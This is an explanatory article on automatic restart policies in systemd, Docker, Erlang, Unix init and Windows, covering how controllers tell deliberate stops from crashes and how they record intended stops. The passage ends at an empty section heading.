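# Automatic restart policies that undo deliberate termination

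## What is an automatic restart policy, and why do systems have one?

An automatic restart policy is a rule under which one program restarts another that has ended. Web servers, databases, telephone exchanges and large clusters of machines commonly use such policies because programs can crash when nobody is watching, and a machine can restart them faster than a person can. The same policy often also restarts programs that somebody ended on purpose.

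For example, many Linux machines run systemd, a program that starts the machine's services and monitors them. Suppose a service's configuration file contains the line `Restart=always`, and an operator who wants to stop the service looks up its process number and types `kill 4312`. The process ends, but about 100 milliseconds later systemd starts a new process, with a new number, to do the same work. systemd is working as configured. According to its manual page, the setting `always` restarts the service however it ended, whether the program finished cleanly, hit a timeout or died from a signal, and 100 milliseconds is the default pause before a restart. If the operator had typed `systemctl stop` and the name of the service, systemd would have ended the process and not restarted it. By default, both commands send the process the same signal, but `kill` bypasses systemd, while `systemctl stop`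 goes through it.

### What an ending leaves behind

A process is one running copy of a program. The kernel, the core of the operating system, gives each process a number and can send it short numbered messages called signals. SIGTERM, signal 15, is a request to terminate. A program can catch it and save its work before exiting, or ignore it. No program can catch or ignore SIGKILL, signal 9, which makes the kernel end the process.

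A process that exits on its own leaves an exit code, a small number that by convention is 0 for success and nonzero for failure. If a signal ended the process, the kernel records the signal's number instead. The parent process (the one that started it) can read this result, but it doesn't include who sent the signal or why.

A worker is the process that does the work and that an operator may want to end. It can also be a container (a group of processes isolated from the rest of the machine, with its own files) or a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). A controller is any program that starts workers and replaces those that end, such as systemd in the example above.

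A crash is an ending that nobody intended, while a deliberate stop is one that someone with authority over the worker intended to be lasting. The exit status that the kernel records may not show which of these happened. When a Linux machine runs out of memory, the kernel sends SIGKILL to some process, and an operator who types `kill -9` sends the same signal. Even a kill by an operator may not be meant to last, since operators often kill a hung worker because they expect the controller to start a fresh one. A controller that treated every kill as a deliberate stop would leave that worker down, whereas `Restart=always` restarts a killed service even when the operator wants it gone.

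### Why restarting works

Restarting by hand is slow. Gray (1985), in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, described a typical outage of a large system of the time. Someone took a few minutes to realize that only a restart would help, and the operator took about five more to save the system's state for later analysis. Then the operating system and the database had to start, followed by the network of terminals, which alone could take an hour. The outage lasted about ninety minutes, and a well-managed conventional system had one roughly every two weeks.

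Availability is the share of time in which a system works:

availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

Here MTBF is the mean time between failures and MTTR is the mean time to repair. A program that fails every two weeks and takes ninety minutes to repair has an availability of 99.6%. Cutting the repair time to one second raises availability to 99.9999%. The program crashes just as often, but its users see a short delay instead of an outage.

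Restarting a process only helps if the new process does not fail in the same way as the old one. Gray, who worked at Tandem Computers, a maker of fault-tolerant machines, conjectured that it usually would not. Design reviews, testing and months of use remove most of the bugs that occur every time. The remaining bugs tend to occur only under rare conditions, such as a full disk, a lost interrupt or two colliding operations, and these conditions have usually passed by the second attempt. He called the faults that return on every retry Bohrbugs, after the solid Bohr atom, and those that vanish Heisenbugs.

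To measure how often retrying works, Gray examined the error logs of the spooler, the program that queues print jobs, on several dozen Tandem systems. When one spooler process detected a fault, it stopped and a sibling process retried the operation. If the sibling failed too, Gray counted the fault as a Bohrbug. Only one of the 132 software faults was a Bohrbug, though this result comes from a single mature program, and Gray presented it as the only experiment he had done on the question. He also cited figures from IBM's MVS/XA operating system, where recovery routines existed for about 90% of the faults in system software and kept the system running 76% of the time. The two rates measure different things, but both support retrying after a fault.

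The paper's larger survey, which is separate from the 1-in-132 count, covered 166 failures on more than 2,000 Tandem systems over seven months. About a third of the failures came from new products with a recurring problem, where a retry is least likely to help. Controllers therefore often have a restart limit, a number of restarts in a given time after which the controller gives up. Erlang/OTP's *Supervisor Behaviour*, the documentation of a widely used set of supervision libraries, describes the limit's purpose as preventing a process from repeatedly dying for the same reason and being restarted. Another measure is back-off, a delay that grows with each failure. In one example from the systemd manual, the delay is 10 seconds before the first restart, then 20, 40, 80 and 160, where it stays. Both measures respond to how often a worker ends, regardless of whether somebody wanted it to end.

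In Gray's survey, system administration was the largest cause of failure. It accounted for 42% of the 107 failures that remained after he set aside the new products and some disc failures, while software accounted for 25%. He concluded that "the only hope is to simplify and reduce human intervention". Automatic restart follows that advice, so a system restarts without waiting for a person who might have decided against it.

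### Letting the worker crash

Gray's numbers support restarting a program that has failed. Joe Armstrong, one of the creators of the programming language Erlang at the telephone company Ericsson, went further and told programmers to let their programs fail. The argument in Armstrong (2003), *Making reliable distributed systems in the presence of software errors*, starts from hardware. A computer that has died cannot repair itself, so a fault-tolerant system needs a second computer that detects the failure and deals with it. Erlang applies the same arrangement to processes. Worker processes do the job, and supervisor processes watch them and start them again. (A supervisor, in general, is a controller that watches particular workers and reacts when one of them exits.)

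Armstrong's favourite example is a function that turns the instruction "load" into the number 1 and "store" into 2, as its specification requires. The specification doesn't cover "jump", so any code the programmer adds for it is a guess. Armstrong would add none and let the process crash. A log records the reason, and another process, with its own state intact, handles the recovery. The thesis supports the method with case studies of commercial products, the largest of which is an Ericsson switch with over a million lines of Erlang. These cases show that the method can work at scale, but they cannot show how much of the reliability came from restarting.

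In its simplest form, a supervisor in the thesis follows two rules. If its parent stops it, it stops all its children. If one of its children dies, it tries to restart that child. An intended stop therefore passes down the hierarchy, and the supervisor treats any other death of a child as a fault to be repaired. The rules have no separate case for an outsider who bypasses the supervisor and kills a child.

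In Erlang, a dying process sends its exit reason to the processes linked to it, including its supervisor. Armstrong complained in a mailing-list post, *Let some other process fix the error (Long)* (2003), that with ordinary Unix processes one can observe the failure but not accurately diagnose the reason. Fritchie (2003) replied under the same title that even Erlang's supervisors make little use of the reason. As far as he knew, it matters to a supervisor only when someone has configured the child so that it may die without a restart, and otherwise it is useful in the log.

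### When stopping and crashing are the same event

In the same year, Candea and Fox (2003) at Stanford proposed a more radical design in *Crash-Only Software*, in which programs have no orderly shutdown. Every program has to survive crashes anyway, and one that does has no strict need for a second way to stop. They summarized the design as stop = crash and start = recover. In what they called a casual comparison, crashing was also faster, with Red Hat 8 taking 75 seconds to come back after a crash and 104 seconds to reboot cleanly. No important data was lost.

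Each component in their design has a power-off switch entirely outside it, such as `kill -9` or turning off the virtual machine in which the component runs. The switch runs none of the component's own code, so it works even if that code is broken. This is attractive to anyone who needs to be able to stop a program, because the program cannot obstruct the switch. The drawback is that the component must be ready to stop at any moment. The design therefore keeps important data in separate stores, and each request carries everything that a fresh copy of the component needs to continue where the old one left off.

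When a component raises an error or fails to answer in time, its peers report it to a recovery agent, which may crash and restart it. Candea and Fox accept that the agent will sometimes restart a healthy component, because a restart does little harm and leaving a faulty component in place may do more. An early prototype completed 78% more client requests under injected faults than a version without these component restarts. Candea and Fox limited their claims to Internet services with short tasks, and they knew of no existing system that had all the properties they wanted.

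The argument for restarting any component that seems to have failed holds as long as an unnecessary restart does little harm, but a restart after a deliberate stop may do a lot. A component that an operator has switched off fails to respond in time, just like one that has crashed, so an agent with no other information would restart it. The restarted component could then resume the request that the operator wanted to interrupt, because the design makes requests easy to resume.

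The record that someone intended a stop must therefore be kept outside the component. The component cannot distinguish a deliberate stop from a crash, and it no longer exists after either. A program that catches SIGTERM could write a note to disk before it exits, but SIGKILL ends it before it can, and the note has no effect unless the controller reads it. The natural place for the record is the controller. A recorded stop is a note in the controller that someone stopped a worker on purpose and that the worker should not start again. If the stop stays in force until someone lifts it by a separate act, it is a latched stop.

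### Two families of controller

Controllers fall into two broad families, and a deliberate stop has to take a different form in each. One family, supervisors, reacts to events. A supervisor starts a worker, waits for it to exit, and then applies its restart policy. Erlang/OTP supervisors work this way, and so does systemd when it restarts a service. The supervisor receives an exit code, a signal number or an exit reason, which may reveal little about why the worker stopped but lets the policy treat different kinds of exit differently.

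The other family works from a desired state, a stored statement of what should be running, such as "three replicas" (three identical copies of a worker). A controller continually compares this statement with what is actually running and corrects any difference. This loop is called reconciliation. The best-known system that uses it is Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines. If an operator kills one of three replicas, the controller starts another. It need not check how the replica ended, and even a complete record of the operator's reasons would not prevent the replacement while the stored number was still three.

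Both ideas appear in early Unix. Its first process, init, is the ancestor of all the others. PWB/UNIX's manual page *init(VIII)*, in a version of 1974, says that init creates a process for each typewriter on which a user might log in. By 1980 administrators could set the rule themselves in a table named inittab. According to UNIX System III's *inittab(5)* (1980), a line with the flag `c` made init run a command again whenever its process died. In System V, a later Unix, the corresponding entry was `respawn`, and *UNIX System V Init and Getty* reports that all getty processes carried it. Getty is the program that offers a login prompt on a terminal. Its process normally ends when the user logs out, and the next user needs a new one, so restarting getty after every ending was correct, and init didn't need to distinguish crashes from other endings.

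The respawn entry also partly described a desired state. It applied only in the run levels (numbered modes of operation of the whole machine) that the line listed, and in the version that Debian documents, a change of run level makes init kill any process that the new level does not include. If an administrator killed a getty, init started another, so getting rid of it meant changing its line in the table. The *inittab.5* manual page of illumos, a present-day descendant of System V, lists an action for this named `off`, which makes init send the process SIGTERM, wait five seconds, and then send SIGKILL.

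## What does the way a process ends reveal about intent?

Init restarted a getty whenever it ended, but most supervisors today let an administrator choose which kinds of ending lead to a restart. Their rules depend mainly on the information a parent process receives when its child ends, which is very limited on Unix-like systems.

### What the parent process learns

When a process ends, the kernel keeps a small record of its process ID, its status and the resources it used. The parent process collects this record by calling `wait`, a system call (a request from a program to the kernel). The status holds either an exit code or the number of the signal that killed the process. According to Linux man-pages' *wait(2)*, the kernel passes on only the lowest eight bits of an exit code, so the parent receives a number from 0 to 255. A program that exits with code 256 therefore appears to have exited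 with 0, which means success.

A more detailed version of the call, `waitid`, also returns a process ID and a user ID, but both belong to the process that ended and don't identify who sent the signal. The parent receives the same status whether a faulty cleanup script sent SIGTERM to the wrong process or an operator typed `kill` on purpose.

The status also depends on how the program responds to the signal. Charles Oliver Nutter used SIGTERM to end a small C program and a small Java program. The C program's parent received 15, the signal's number, while the Java program's parent received 36608 (143 × 256), which means the program exited on its own with code 143. Nutter called the Java result nonsense. Holmes (2018), of Oracle, replied in *Misbehaving exit status from Hotspot* that Java was working as expected. Java catches SIGTERM, finishes running the program's shutdown code, and then exits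 with 128 plus the signal's number. When Nutter ran the same Java program with an option that stops Java from catching the signal, the parent received 15.

Unix shells use the same formula, so a wrapper script that passes on its program's exit status also returns 143 when SIGTERM kills the program. An exit code of 143 therefore suggests to the parent process that someone sent SIGTERM, but any program can exit with that code for other reasons.

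### Two senders of SIGKILL

A program cannot catch SIGKILL and choose its own exit status, so its parent always sees that signal 9 killed it. From that status, the parent cannot tell whether an operator ran `kill -9` or the Linux kernel's out-of-memory killer ended the process because memory ran short. The operator may want the program to stay stopped, whereas an out-of-memory kill is a crash.

A manager that sees a process die from signal 9 can check whether Linux's count of out-of-memory kills has risen. Linux keeps this count for each control group, a set of processes whose memory and other resources the kernel measures and limits together. The kernel change *mm/oom_kill* added the count to each group's `memory.events` file. Before then, according to the change's description, the only way to monitor these kills was to search the kernel log for particular words.

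The count can mislead, though. A later Linux kernel change, *mm/memcg*, describes a container manager that reported a container as killed for lack of memory whenever its count was above zero. Some containers create smaller control groups inside themselves, and a kill in one of these raises the container's count even if the rest of the container keeps running. If the kernel killed one such inner group in the morning and an operator killed the whole container in the afternoon, the manager would wrongly report that the container was killed for lack of memory. The change added a separate count for kills that take down a whole group.

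A missed deadline is another kind of evidence. If a service's configuration sets `WatchdogSec=`, the service must regularly send systemd a short message to show that it is still working. If no message arrives within the configured time, systemd marks the service as failed and ends it with the signal SIGABRT. Because systemd sent the signal itself, it can identify why the process died, but it can't determine why the messages stopped. An operator who freezes a process to examine it also stops the messages, and systemd would end the frozen process and, under several of its settings, start a new one.

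### systemd's rules

systemd combines all this evidence into six kinds of ending, and the `Restart=` setting determines which of them lead to a restart. The setting has seven possible values. The default is `no`, which never restarts the service. The table in the systemd manual gives the effect of the other six:

| How the service ended | `always` | `on-success` | `on-failure` | `on-abnormal` | `on-abort` | `on-watchdog` |
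|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean code or signal | restart | restart | – | – | – | – |
| Unclean exit code | restart | – | restart | – | – | – |
| Unclean signal | restart | – | restart | restart | restart | – |
| Timeout | restart | – | restart | restart | – | – |
| Missed watchdog deadline | restart | – | restart | restart | – | restart |
| Out-of-memory kill | restart | – | restart | restart | – | – |

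A clean exit is generally one whose exit code or signal the controller counts as success. For systemd, that is exit code 0 or termination by SIGHUP, SIGINT, SIGTERM or SIGPIPE. Every other code or signal is unclean unless the administrator lists it as a success. The timeout row covers a service that takes too long to start, stop or reload its configuration.

The four signals are on the list because a background service should catch them and shut down in good order, but many programs don't. According to a comment in systemd's source code, in a patch that CentOS distributes, a missing handler does not make the shutdown unclean. The patch also removes this allowance for programs that do not run in the background. In the current manual, the allowance excludes `oneshot` services, which perform one task and finish. A `oneshot` service that dies from SIGTERM has probably left its task unfinished,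 so systemd counts the death as a failure.

The list is a reasonable guess about intent for SIGTERM and SIGINT, since people usually send these signals to stop a program. But the kernel sends SIGPIPE when a program writes to a connection whose other end has closed, which can happen without anyone's involvement. A network service that dies because it doesn't handle SIGPIPE has a bug, but `on-failure` doesn't restart it.

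The manual recommends `on-failure` for long-running services. It suggests `on-abnormal` for services that should be able to terminate themselves, because under that setting a program can exit with any code without being restarted.

The service file for the database server MariaDB used `on-abort`, which restarts a service after an unclean signal but not after an out-of-memory kill. Systemd would therefore restart the database if an operator killed it with `kill -9`, but leave it down if the kernel killed it for lack of memory. Systemd had the evidence to tell these two cases apart, but the setting was backwards for anyone who wanted crashes repaired and deliberate stops respected. *Systemd*, an entry in MariaDB's bug tracker, proposes restarting after an out-of-memory kill and discusses `on-abnormal` as the remedy. According to a comment in the service file, MariaDB avoided `on-failure` because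 a misconfigured server would exit with an error code on every attempt, so restarting it would achieve nothing.

### One command, three programs

Suppose an operator wants three services gone and runs `kill` on each process ID. All three receive SIGTERM. The first program has no handler and dies from the signal. The second catches it, saves its work and exits with code 0. The third, a Java program, exits with code 143. The operator then repeats the process with `kill -9`.

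| Command | Program's response | What systemd receives | `always` | `on-failure` | `on-abnormal` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `kill` | dies from the signal | signal 15 (clean) | returns | stays down | stays down |
| `kill` | catches it, exits with 0 | code 0 (clean) | returns | stays down | stays down |
| `kill` | Java, exits with 143 | code 143 (unclean) | returns | returns | stays down |
| `kill -9` | none possible | signal 9 (unclean) | returns | returns | returns |

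Under `on-failure`, systemd restarts the Java program after a plain `kill`, even though its shutdown was as orderly as the second program's. An operator who loses patience and moves from `kill` to `kill -9` is more certain to end the process, but also makes systemd more likely to start another. Under `on-abnormal`, all three programs stay down after a plain `kill` but restart after `kill -9`.

In 2011 a user complained on systemd's mailing list that his Java service went into the failed state whenever he stopped it through `systemctl`, and that Java gave him no way to exit with 0 after SIGTERM. systemd didn't restart the service, because the stop had gone through systemd, but it wrongly recorded a failure. In *Cannot make java exit 0 on SIGTERM*, Poettering (2011) suggested putting a minus sign before the command in the service file, which makes systemd treat any failure of the command as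 success. This prevents the false failure reports, but a Java program that really crashes would also count as having exited cleanly, and `on-failure` would not restart it.

A later, more precise setting, `SuccessExitStatus=`, adds particular codes or signals to the clean list. In *systemd SuccessExitStatus=143 of Java gateway*, Ruiten proposed the line `SuccessExitStatus=143` for a Java component of the monitoring system Zabbix. With this line, the third row of the table above matches the second. The setting doesn't stop `always` from restarting the service, because `always` restarts after clean exits too.

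An administrator can list exit codes or signals in `RestartPreventExitStatus=` to keep a service down after it ends with one of them, whatever `Restart=` is set to. (`RestartForceExitStatus=` does the reverse and forces a restart.) If the programmer and the administrator agree on an unused code, say 90, the program can exit with 90 when it receives an instruction to stop for good, and systemd will not restart it, even under `always`. This method requires a working program that receives the instruction and has time to exit, and an operator who uses `kill -9` may not have one.

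The administrator could also list SIGKILL itself. systemd would then leave the service down after every `kill -9`, but according to the manual's description of the setting, it would also do so when the out-of-memory killer ended the service's main process with the same signal.

### Other definitions of failure

Docker, a widely used program for running containers, also has a policy named `on-failure`, but with a simpler test. According to Docker's *Start containers automatically*, the policy restarts a container that exits with any code other than zero. An administrator can limit the number of attempts. Docker has no list of clean signals and no equivalent of `SuccessExitStatus=`. If an operator bypasses Docker and sends SIGTERM straight to a Java program that is a container's main process, the program exits with 143 and Docker restarts the container. On systemd, the administrator could have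 declared 143 a success. A program that catches the signal and exits with 0 stays down under both systems, so with Docker, whether a program stays down after a direct `kill` depends entirely on the exit code the programmer chose.

Windows instead relies on each service to report changes in its state to the Service Control Manager, which starts and stops background services. Microsoft's *SERVICE_FAILURE_ACTIONSA structure (winsvc.h)* defines a service as failed when it terminates without reporting the state `SERVICE_STOPPED`. The manager counts these failures and responds to each with the corresponding action from a list that the administrator has set, for example a restart after the first failure and a reboot of the machine after the third. If there are more failures than listed actions, the manager repeats the last action.

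By default, Windows treats a service as failed only if its process ends without reporting `SERVICE_STOPPED`, so a service that reports this status with an error code has not failed. An operator who ends the process from outside gives it no chance to report, so Windows treats this as a failure, much as systemd's `on-failure` treats `kill -9`.

Windows relies on a service's own reports to distinguish a failure from a deliberate stop, so a misleading report can prevent a restart. In one bug report for the MongoDB database, a cluster of Windows machines rebooted and one service started before the configuration servers it needed. It could not connect, so it stopped. The administrator had set Windows to restart the service on failure, and a later attempt might well have succeeded, but Windows did not restart it. The person who reported the problem believed that the program sent `SERVICE_STOPPED`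 on every exit, whatever the cause. A report to Apache describes the same effect in a tool that runs Java programs as Windows services. When a program crashed, the tool passed on its error code but also reported that the service had stopped, and that report alone prevented recovery. The proposed fix was for the tool to exit without notifying Windows.

Windows has had another remedy since Vista, a setting called `fFailureActionsOnNonCrashFailures`. According to Microsoft's *SERVICE_FAILURE_ACTIONS_FLAG*, when the setting is on, a service that reports `SERVICE_STOPPED` with a nonzero error code also counts as failed. A change to the setting takes effect the next time the system starts. Someone has to turn it on, however, and *Elastic Agent service installed on Windows without noncrash failure flag* reports that a monitoring program's official installer did not, so Windows would not restart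 the program after it exited with an error.

### When two causes leave the same evidence

These systems use different evidence, but the same argument limits all of them. Take a deliberate stop *d* and a crash *c*, and write *E(d)* and *E(c)* for the evidence that each leaves with the controller. A rule *R* that reads only the evidence turns it into one of two answers, restart or leave down. Now suppose that the evidence is identical:

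E(d) = E(c), and therefore R(E(d)) = R(E(c)).

The rule must treat both endings alike, so it will either restart a worker that was stopped deliberately or leave a crashed one down. A more elaborate rule does not help, because it still receives the same input in both cases. A rule that chose at random would handle some stops and some crashes correctly but mishandle the rest.

The argument applies to a Unix status, an Erlang exit reason or a Windows report only when different causes leave identical evidence. New evidence can distinguish causes that used to look the same, as the kernel's count of out-of-memory kills does for many deaths from SIGKILL. But the way a process ends cannot distinguish an operator's `kill -9` from one that a faulty script sends by mistake, because the kernel handles both the same way. Distinguishing them requires other information, such as a stop request that the operator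 made through the manager.

A restart rule can err by restarting a worker that somebody wanted to end or by leaving a crashed worker down. Which errors it makes depends on the `Restart=` value. `always` repairs every fault it can but also undoes every direct kill, while `no` leaves the service down in both cases. `on-failure` treats SIGTERM as deliberate and SIGKILL as a fault, so it leaves a service down after a stray SIGTERM and restarts one after a deliberate `kill -9`.

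If a failed worker is not restarted automatically, the outage lasts until a person notices and starts it again, which took about ninety minutes in Gray's example of a large system. Users complain and monitoring programs raise alarms, so somebody usually notices. When a restart policy undoes a deliberate stop, the mistake can be harder to see. If an operator kills a program that is deleting the wrong files, a new copy may resume deleting them a tenth of a second later, and any monitoring program that checks whether the service is running will report that it is. The operator, who saw the process end, may already have moved on to something else.

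For endings that look identical, the better rule depends on how often each cause occurs and how much each error costs. Let *q* be the share of these endings that are deliberate stops, *U* the cost of undoing a stop and *F* the cost of leaving a fault unrepaired. Restarting is cheaper on average when

q × U < (1 − q) × F.

An operator who kills a hung worker to get a fresh one wants the restart, so this calculation counts that kill as a crash. If one ending in twenty is a deliberate stop, restarting does less harm overall unless undoing a stop is more than nineteen times as harmful as leaving a failed process down. That is rarely true of an ordinary web server, which is a good reason to restart it after every unclean ending. But the administrator has to choose the setting in advance, based on average harm, and the harm of undoing a particular stop can be far from the average. If an operator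 kills the same server because an intruder has taken control of it, the policy restarts it just as it did after earlier crashes.

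## How do process managers remember that a stop was intended?

When an operator stops a worker through its manager, the manager can record that the stop is intentional before it sends the signal. When the worker exits, the manager can check that record instead of inferring the operator's intent from the exit status. Managers differ in where they keep the record, which restart policies take account of it, and what erases it, and these details determine how long a stop lasts.

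### The stop flag in systemd

When an operator runs `systemctl stop` with the name of a service, `systemctl` sends the request to systemd, which queues it as a stop job. To carry out the job, systemd runs a function named `service_stop`. In one version of systemd's source code, this function sets a field named `forbid_restart` to true before it begins to end the service.

The next step depends on the service's state. If the service is running normally, systemd runs any configured stop command, then sends SIGTERM, and by default sends SIGKILL if the service has not ended within a time limit. If the service is still starting, systemd skips the stop command and sends SIGTERM. If the service has crashed and systemd is waiting to restart it, there is no process to signal, so systemd marks the service as dead and cancels the restart.

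Once the service has ended, another function, `service_shall_restart`, makes four checks in a fixed order and stops at the first one that applies:

1. If `forbid_restart` is true, systemd does not restart the service.
2. If the service ended with a code or signal listed in `RestartPreventExitStatus=`, systemd does not restart it.
3. If the code or signal is in `RestartForceExitStatus=`, systemd restarts it.
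4. Otherwise the `Restart=` setting decides.

After `systemctl stop`, the function never reaches the third or fourth check, so neither `RestartForceExitStatus=` nor `Restart=always` has any effect. The manual says that systemd will "always" restart a service whose exit code is in `RestartForceExitStatus=`, but in the code an operator's stop takes precedence. How the process ended doesn't matter either. A program that ignores SIGTERM until systemd kills it has exceeded the time limit for stopping. `on-failure` normally restarts a service after such a timeout, but here systemd leaves it down.

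A service can also crash just as an operator stops it, when the stop job may still be in the queue and `service_stop` has not yet set the flag. systemd looks for a waiting stop job when the service dies, and ignores `Restart=` if it finds one. It looks again when the restart delay ends. Without these checks, an automatic restart could undo a stop the operator had already requested.

systemd sets `forbid_restart` back to false as soon as it has dealt with the service's death, because the next ending may be a crash. It also clears the flag whenever it starts a service. The second reset is necessary because systemd carries out an automatic restart as a stop followed by a start, and the stop half runs `service_stop`, which sets the flag. If the start half did not clear it, systemd would repair a service's first crash and then treat the second as a deliberate stop.

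The source code gives "manual stop" as the reason when the flag prevents a restart, but the flag also covers stops that nobody requested for that particular service. For example, systemd by default stops ordinary services when the machine shuts down, and these stops go through the same function. A service can also send systemd a message that it is about to stop, but this message does not set the flag, so under `always` systemd restarts the service after it exits.

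Systemd clears the flag early, but the service stays down because systemd applies `Restart=` only when a process ends, and no process is left to end. If another program then requests a start, systemd starts the service despite the earlier stop. In the terms used above, `systemctl stop` is recorded for a single ending but not latched.

### What Docker does before it sends the signal

Docker keeps its record of an intended stop for longer. The Docker daemon, a background program, manages all the containers on a machine and receives requests from commands such as `docker stop` and `docker kill`. `docker stop` sends a container its configured stop signal (SIGTERM by default), then SIGKILL if the container takes too long to exit. `docker kill` sends SIGKILL immediately, or another signal if the operator specifies one.

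In the source code of Moby, the open-source project from which Docker is built, a function named `killWithSignal` does this work in the following order:

1. It locks the container's record so that no other part of the daemon can change it.
2. It calls `ExitOnNext`, which cancels the container's restart manager, the part of Docker that decides on restarts.
3. It sets a flag named `HasBeenManuallyStopped` to true and saves the container's record to disk.
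4. It sends the signal.

A container may die within a fraction of a second of receiving the signal. The function that handles its exit needs the lock that `killWithSignal` holds, so it can't run until `killWithSignal` has finished, and by then both notes are in place.

Saving the record before sending the signal also protects the stop if the daemon fails between the two steps. At worst, the disk holds a record of a stop for a container that never received the signal. In the opposite order, the container could be dead and a new daemon would have no record that the stop was deliberate. If the save fails, for example because the disk is full, Docker logs a warning, sends the signal anyway, and tries to save the record again when the container exits.

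Docker's back-off makes a container that keeps crashing spend much of its time waiting to restart. If an operator stops it during a wait, there is no process to signal, and `killWithSignal` returns after the third step. The cancellation ends the wait, and Docker marks the container as stopped. Docker's developers settled on this approach early. In *Honor the restarting state in Stop*, Crosby added the check for a waiting container to code that already called `ExitOnNext` before sending the signal.

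### Why a stop can end when Docker restarts

When a container exits, Moby's exit handler passes three things to a function named `ShouldRestart`: the exit code, the manual-stop flag and how long the container ran. An older version of Docker's source code shows how the function decides. If the policy is `no`, it returns false. If someone has cancelled the restart manager, it refuses to restart the container. Only then does it look at the other policies:

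- `always` restarts the container without reading the flag.
- `unless-stopped` restarts it if the flag is false.
- `on-failure` considers only the exit code and the limit on attempts, and does not read the flag.

Docker records a deliberate stop in two places, as a cancellation in the daemon's memory and as a flag on disk. Under `always`, only the cancellation keeps the container down. When the daemon restarts, for example because the machine rebooted after an update, it creates a new restart manager with nothing cancelled and starts the container again, because `always` ignores the flag. Under `unless-stopped`, Docker reads the flag and leaves the container down.

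This agrees with Docker's documentation, which says that after a manual stop Docker ignores the restart policy until the daemon restarts or someone restarts the container by hand. Deng (2017), in *fix unless-stopped unexpected behavior*, extended a test that shows the same difference. The test starts one container with `always` and two with `unless-stopped`, stops all three and restarts the daemon. Only the `always` container should then be running. The test then starts the other two by hand and restarts the daemon again, after which all three should be running.

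| What happens | `always` | `unless-stopped` |
|---|---|---|
| The container crashes | restarts | restarts |
| An operator runs `docker stop` | stays down | stays down |
| The daemon restarts after that stop | starts | stays down |
| The daemon restarts while the container is running | starts | starts |

The last row needs an exception in the code. A daemon that shuts down normally also stops its containers, and if it recorded these as manual stops, no `unless-stopped` container would restart after a reboot. `killWithSignal` therefore leaves the flag unchanged while the daemon is shutting down. The exit handler temporarily treats the containers as stopped so that Docker does not restart them during the shutdown, but it doesn't save this as a manual stop.

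Docker's documentation is less clear. It says that a container under `unless-stopped` does not restart after a daemon restart if it stopped "manually or otherwise". A reply in the forum thread *Restart= unless-stopped env not working* concludes that such a container always stays stopped when the daemon starts. This conflicts with Deng's test, which checks that both `unless-stopped` containers are running after the second daemon restart.

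Some users have nevertheless seen what the forum reply describes. simonberger reports in *Restart policy unless-stopped no longer working (since 4.42.0)* that containers with `unless-stopped` stayed down after a user shut down and restarted Docker Desktop, the version of Docker for personal computers, while containers with `always` came back. The cause isn't clear from the report. One possibility that fits the code is that something stopped the containers through Docker before the daemon had marked itself as shutting down, so the daemon recorded manual stops.

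Deng's change also dealt with containers that crash repeatedly. One of the two `unless-stopped` containers in the test runs `false`, which immediately exits with an error, so Docker is nearly always restarting it or waiting to do so. Docker used to clear the manual-stop flag at every start, including automatic ones, so a restart already under way could erase the record of a stop. After the change, automatic restarts no longer clear the flag, but a start by an operator still does.

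The flag can also be lost if an administrator directly uses containerd, the separate program through which Docker runs its containers. If Docker detects that someone has started one of its stopped containers this way, it marks the container as running and clears the flag.

The name `unless-stopped` can also mislead, because only stops made through Docker count. If an operator runs `kill -9` on the container's main process from the host, Docker has not cancelled the restart manager or set the flag, so it restarts the container. It also restarts a container whose program finished its work and exited with code 0.

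An operator who has already stopped an `always` container can still make the stop outlast a reboot by changing the container's policy with `docker update --restart unless-stopped`. Docker saves the flag under every policy, so the next daemon should read the flag from the earlier stop and leave the container stopped. Setting the policy to `no` should also work, but then Docker would not restart the container if it crashed after someone started it again.

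### When Docker mistakes a reload for a stop

Signals have uses besides ending programs. Many background programs reload their configuration when they receive SIGHUP, and Java programs print what each thread is doing when they receive SIGQUIT. An operator can use `docker kill` to send either signal to such a program without stopping it.

Docker's `killWithSignal` function sets the manual-stop flag for every signal it sends, unless the daemon is shutting down. If the container has no configured stop signal, the function also cancels the restart manager every time. Suppose an operator changes a web server's configuration and runs `docker kill --signal=HUP web`. The server loads the new configuration and keeps running. When it crashes three weeks later, Docker doesn't restart it, because the HUP signal set the manual-stop flag.

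The result depends on the policy and on whether the container has a configured stop signal:

| What happens after the reload | `always` | `unless-stopped` |
|---|---|---|
| Crash, with no stop signal configured | stays down | stays down |
| Crash, with a stop signal other than SIGHUP | restarts | stays down |
| The daemon restarts while the container is running | starts | stays down |

`on-failure` gives the same results as `always` in the first two rows if the crash leaves a nonzero exit code and the container has attempts left. `unless-stopped` gives the worst results because it is the only policy that reads the flag, which makes both real and false stops last longer than they do under `always`.

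The bug report *docker kill prevents containers with unless-stopped restart policy to be started after reboot* describes the case in the third row of the table. The container keeps running after the signal, and `docker inspect`, which prints a container's details, shows no change. An operator would therefore have no warning before the next reboot.

In another case, posted as *I enabled docker container*, a user wanted to test whether a container under `always` would recover from a crash. The user sent it SIGHUP through `docker kill`, and the container ended and stayed down until the user restarted the Docker daemon. The test could not have worked, because Docker doesn't treat a signal sent through it as a crash. Someone recommended `on-failure` in a reply, arguing that SIGHUP is not a normal exit. According to the code, this would not have helped unless the container had a different stop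 signal, because `ShouldRestart` checks for a cancellation before it checks any policy. Sending `kill -9` directly to the container's main process would have been a better test.

Docker's developers have tried to separate the two uses of `docker kill`. *Taking stop-signal into account when docker kill* (Demeester, 2016) changed `killWithSignal` so that, for a container with a configured stop signal, only that signal cancels the restart manager. But the change did not apply to the line that sets the manual-stop flag, which is why the two policies differ in the second row of the table. One of the accompanying tests was meant to show that a different signal leaves the restart policy in force, but it ran a container without a restart policy, so it could not have shown Docker restarting a container.

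The change also caused the opposite error. When an operator ran a plain `docker kill` on a container with a configured stop signal, Docker sent SIGKILL. Because SIGKILL was not the configured signal, Docker did not cancel the restart manager, and the container restarted. *Check signal is unset before using user stopsignal* (Goff, 2017) fixed this seven months later, and SIGKILL now always cancels restarts.

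One form of that error remains. If a container's stop signal is SIGQUIT and an operator ends the container with `docker kill --signal=TERM`, Docker doesn't cancel the restart manager, so it restarts the container under the `always` policy. `docker stop` avoids this because it sends the container's own stop signal.

Both errors arise because `docker kill` has to infer the operator's intention from the signal number, the same weak evidence a manager has when a process dies unexpectedly. systemd avoids this by having separate requests. `systemctl reload` can also send SIGHUP to a service, but it runs a different function from `systemctl stop` and doesn't change `forbid_restart`. To reload a container's main process without Docker recording a stop, an operator can send it SIGHUP directly with the ordinary `kill` command. Bypassing Docker is a mistake, though, when the operator wants the container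 to stay down.

### A label that another program must set

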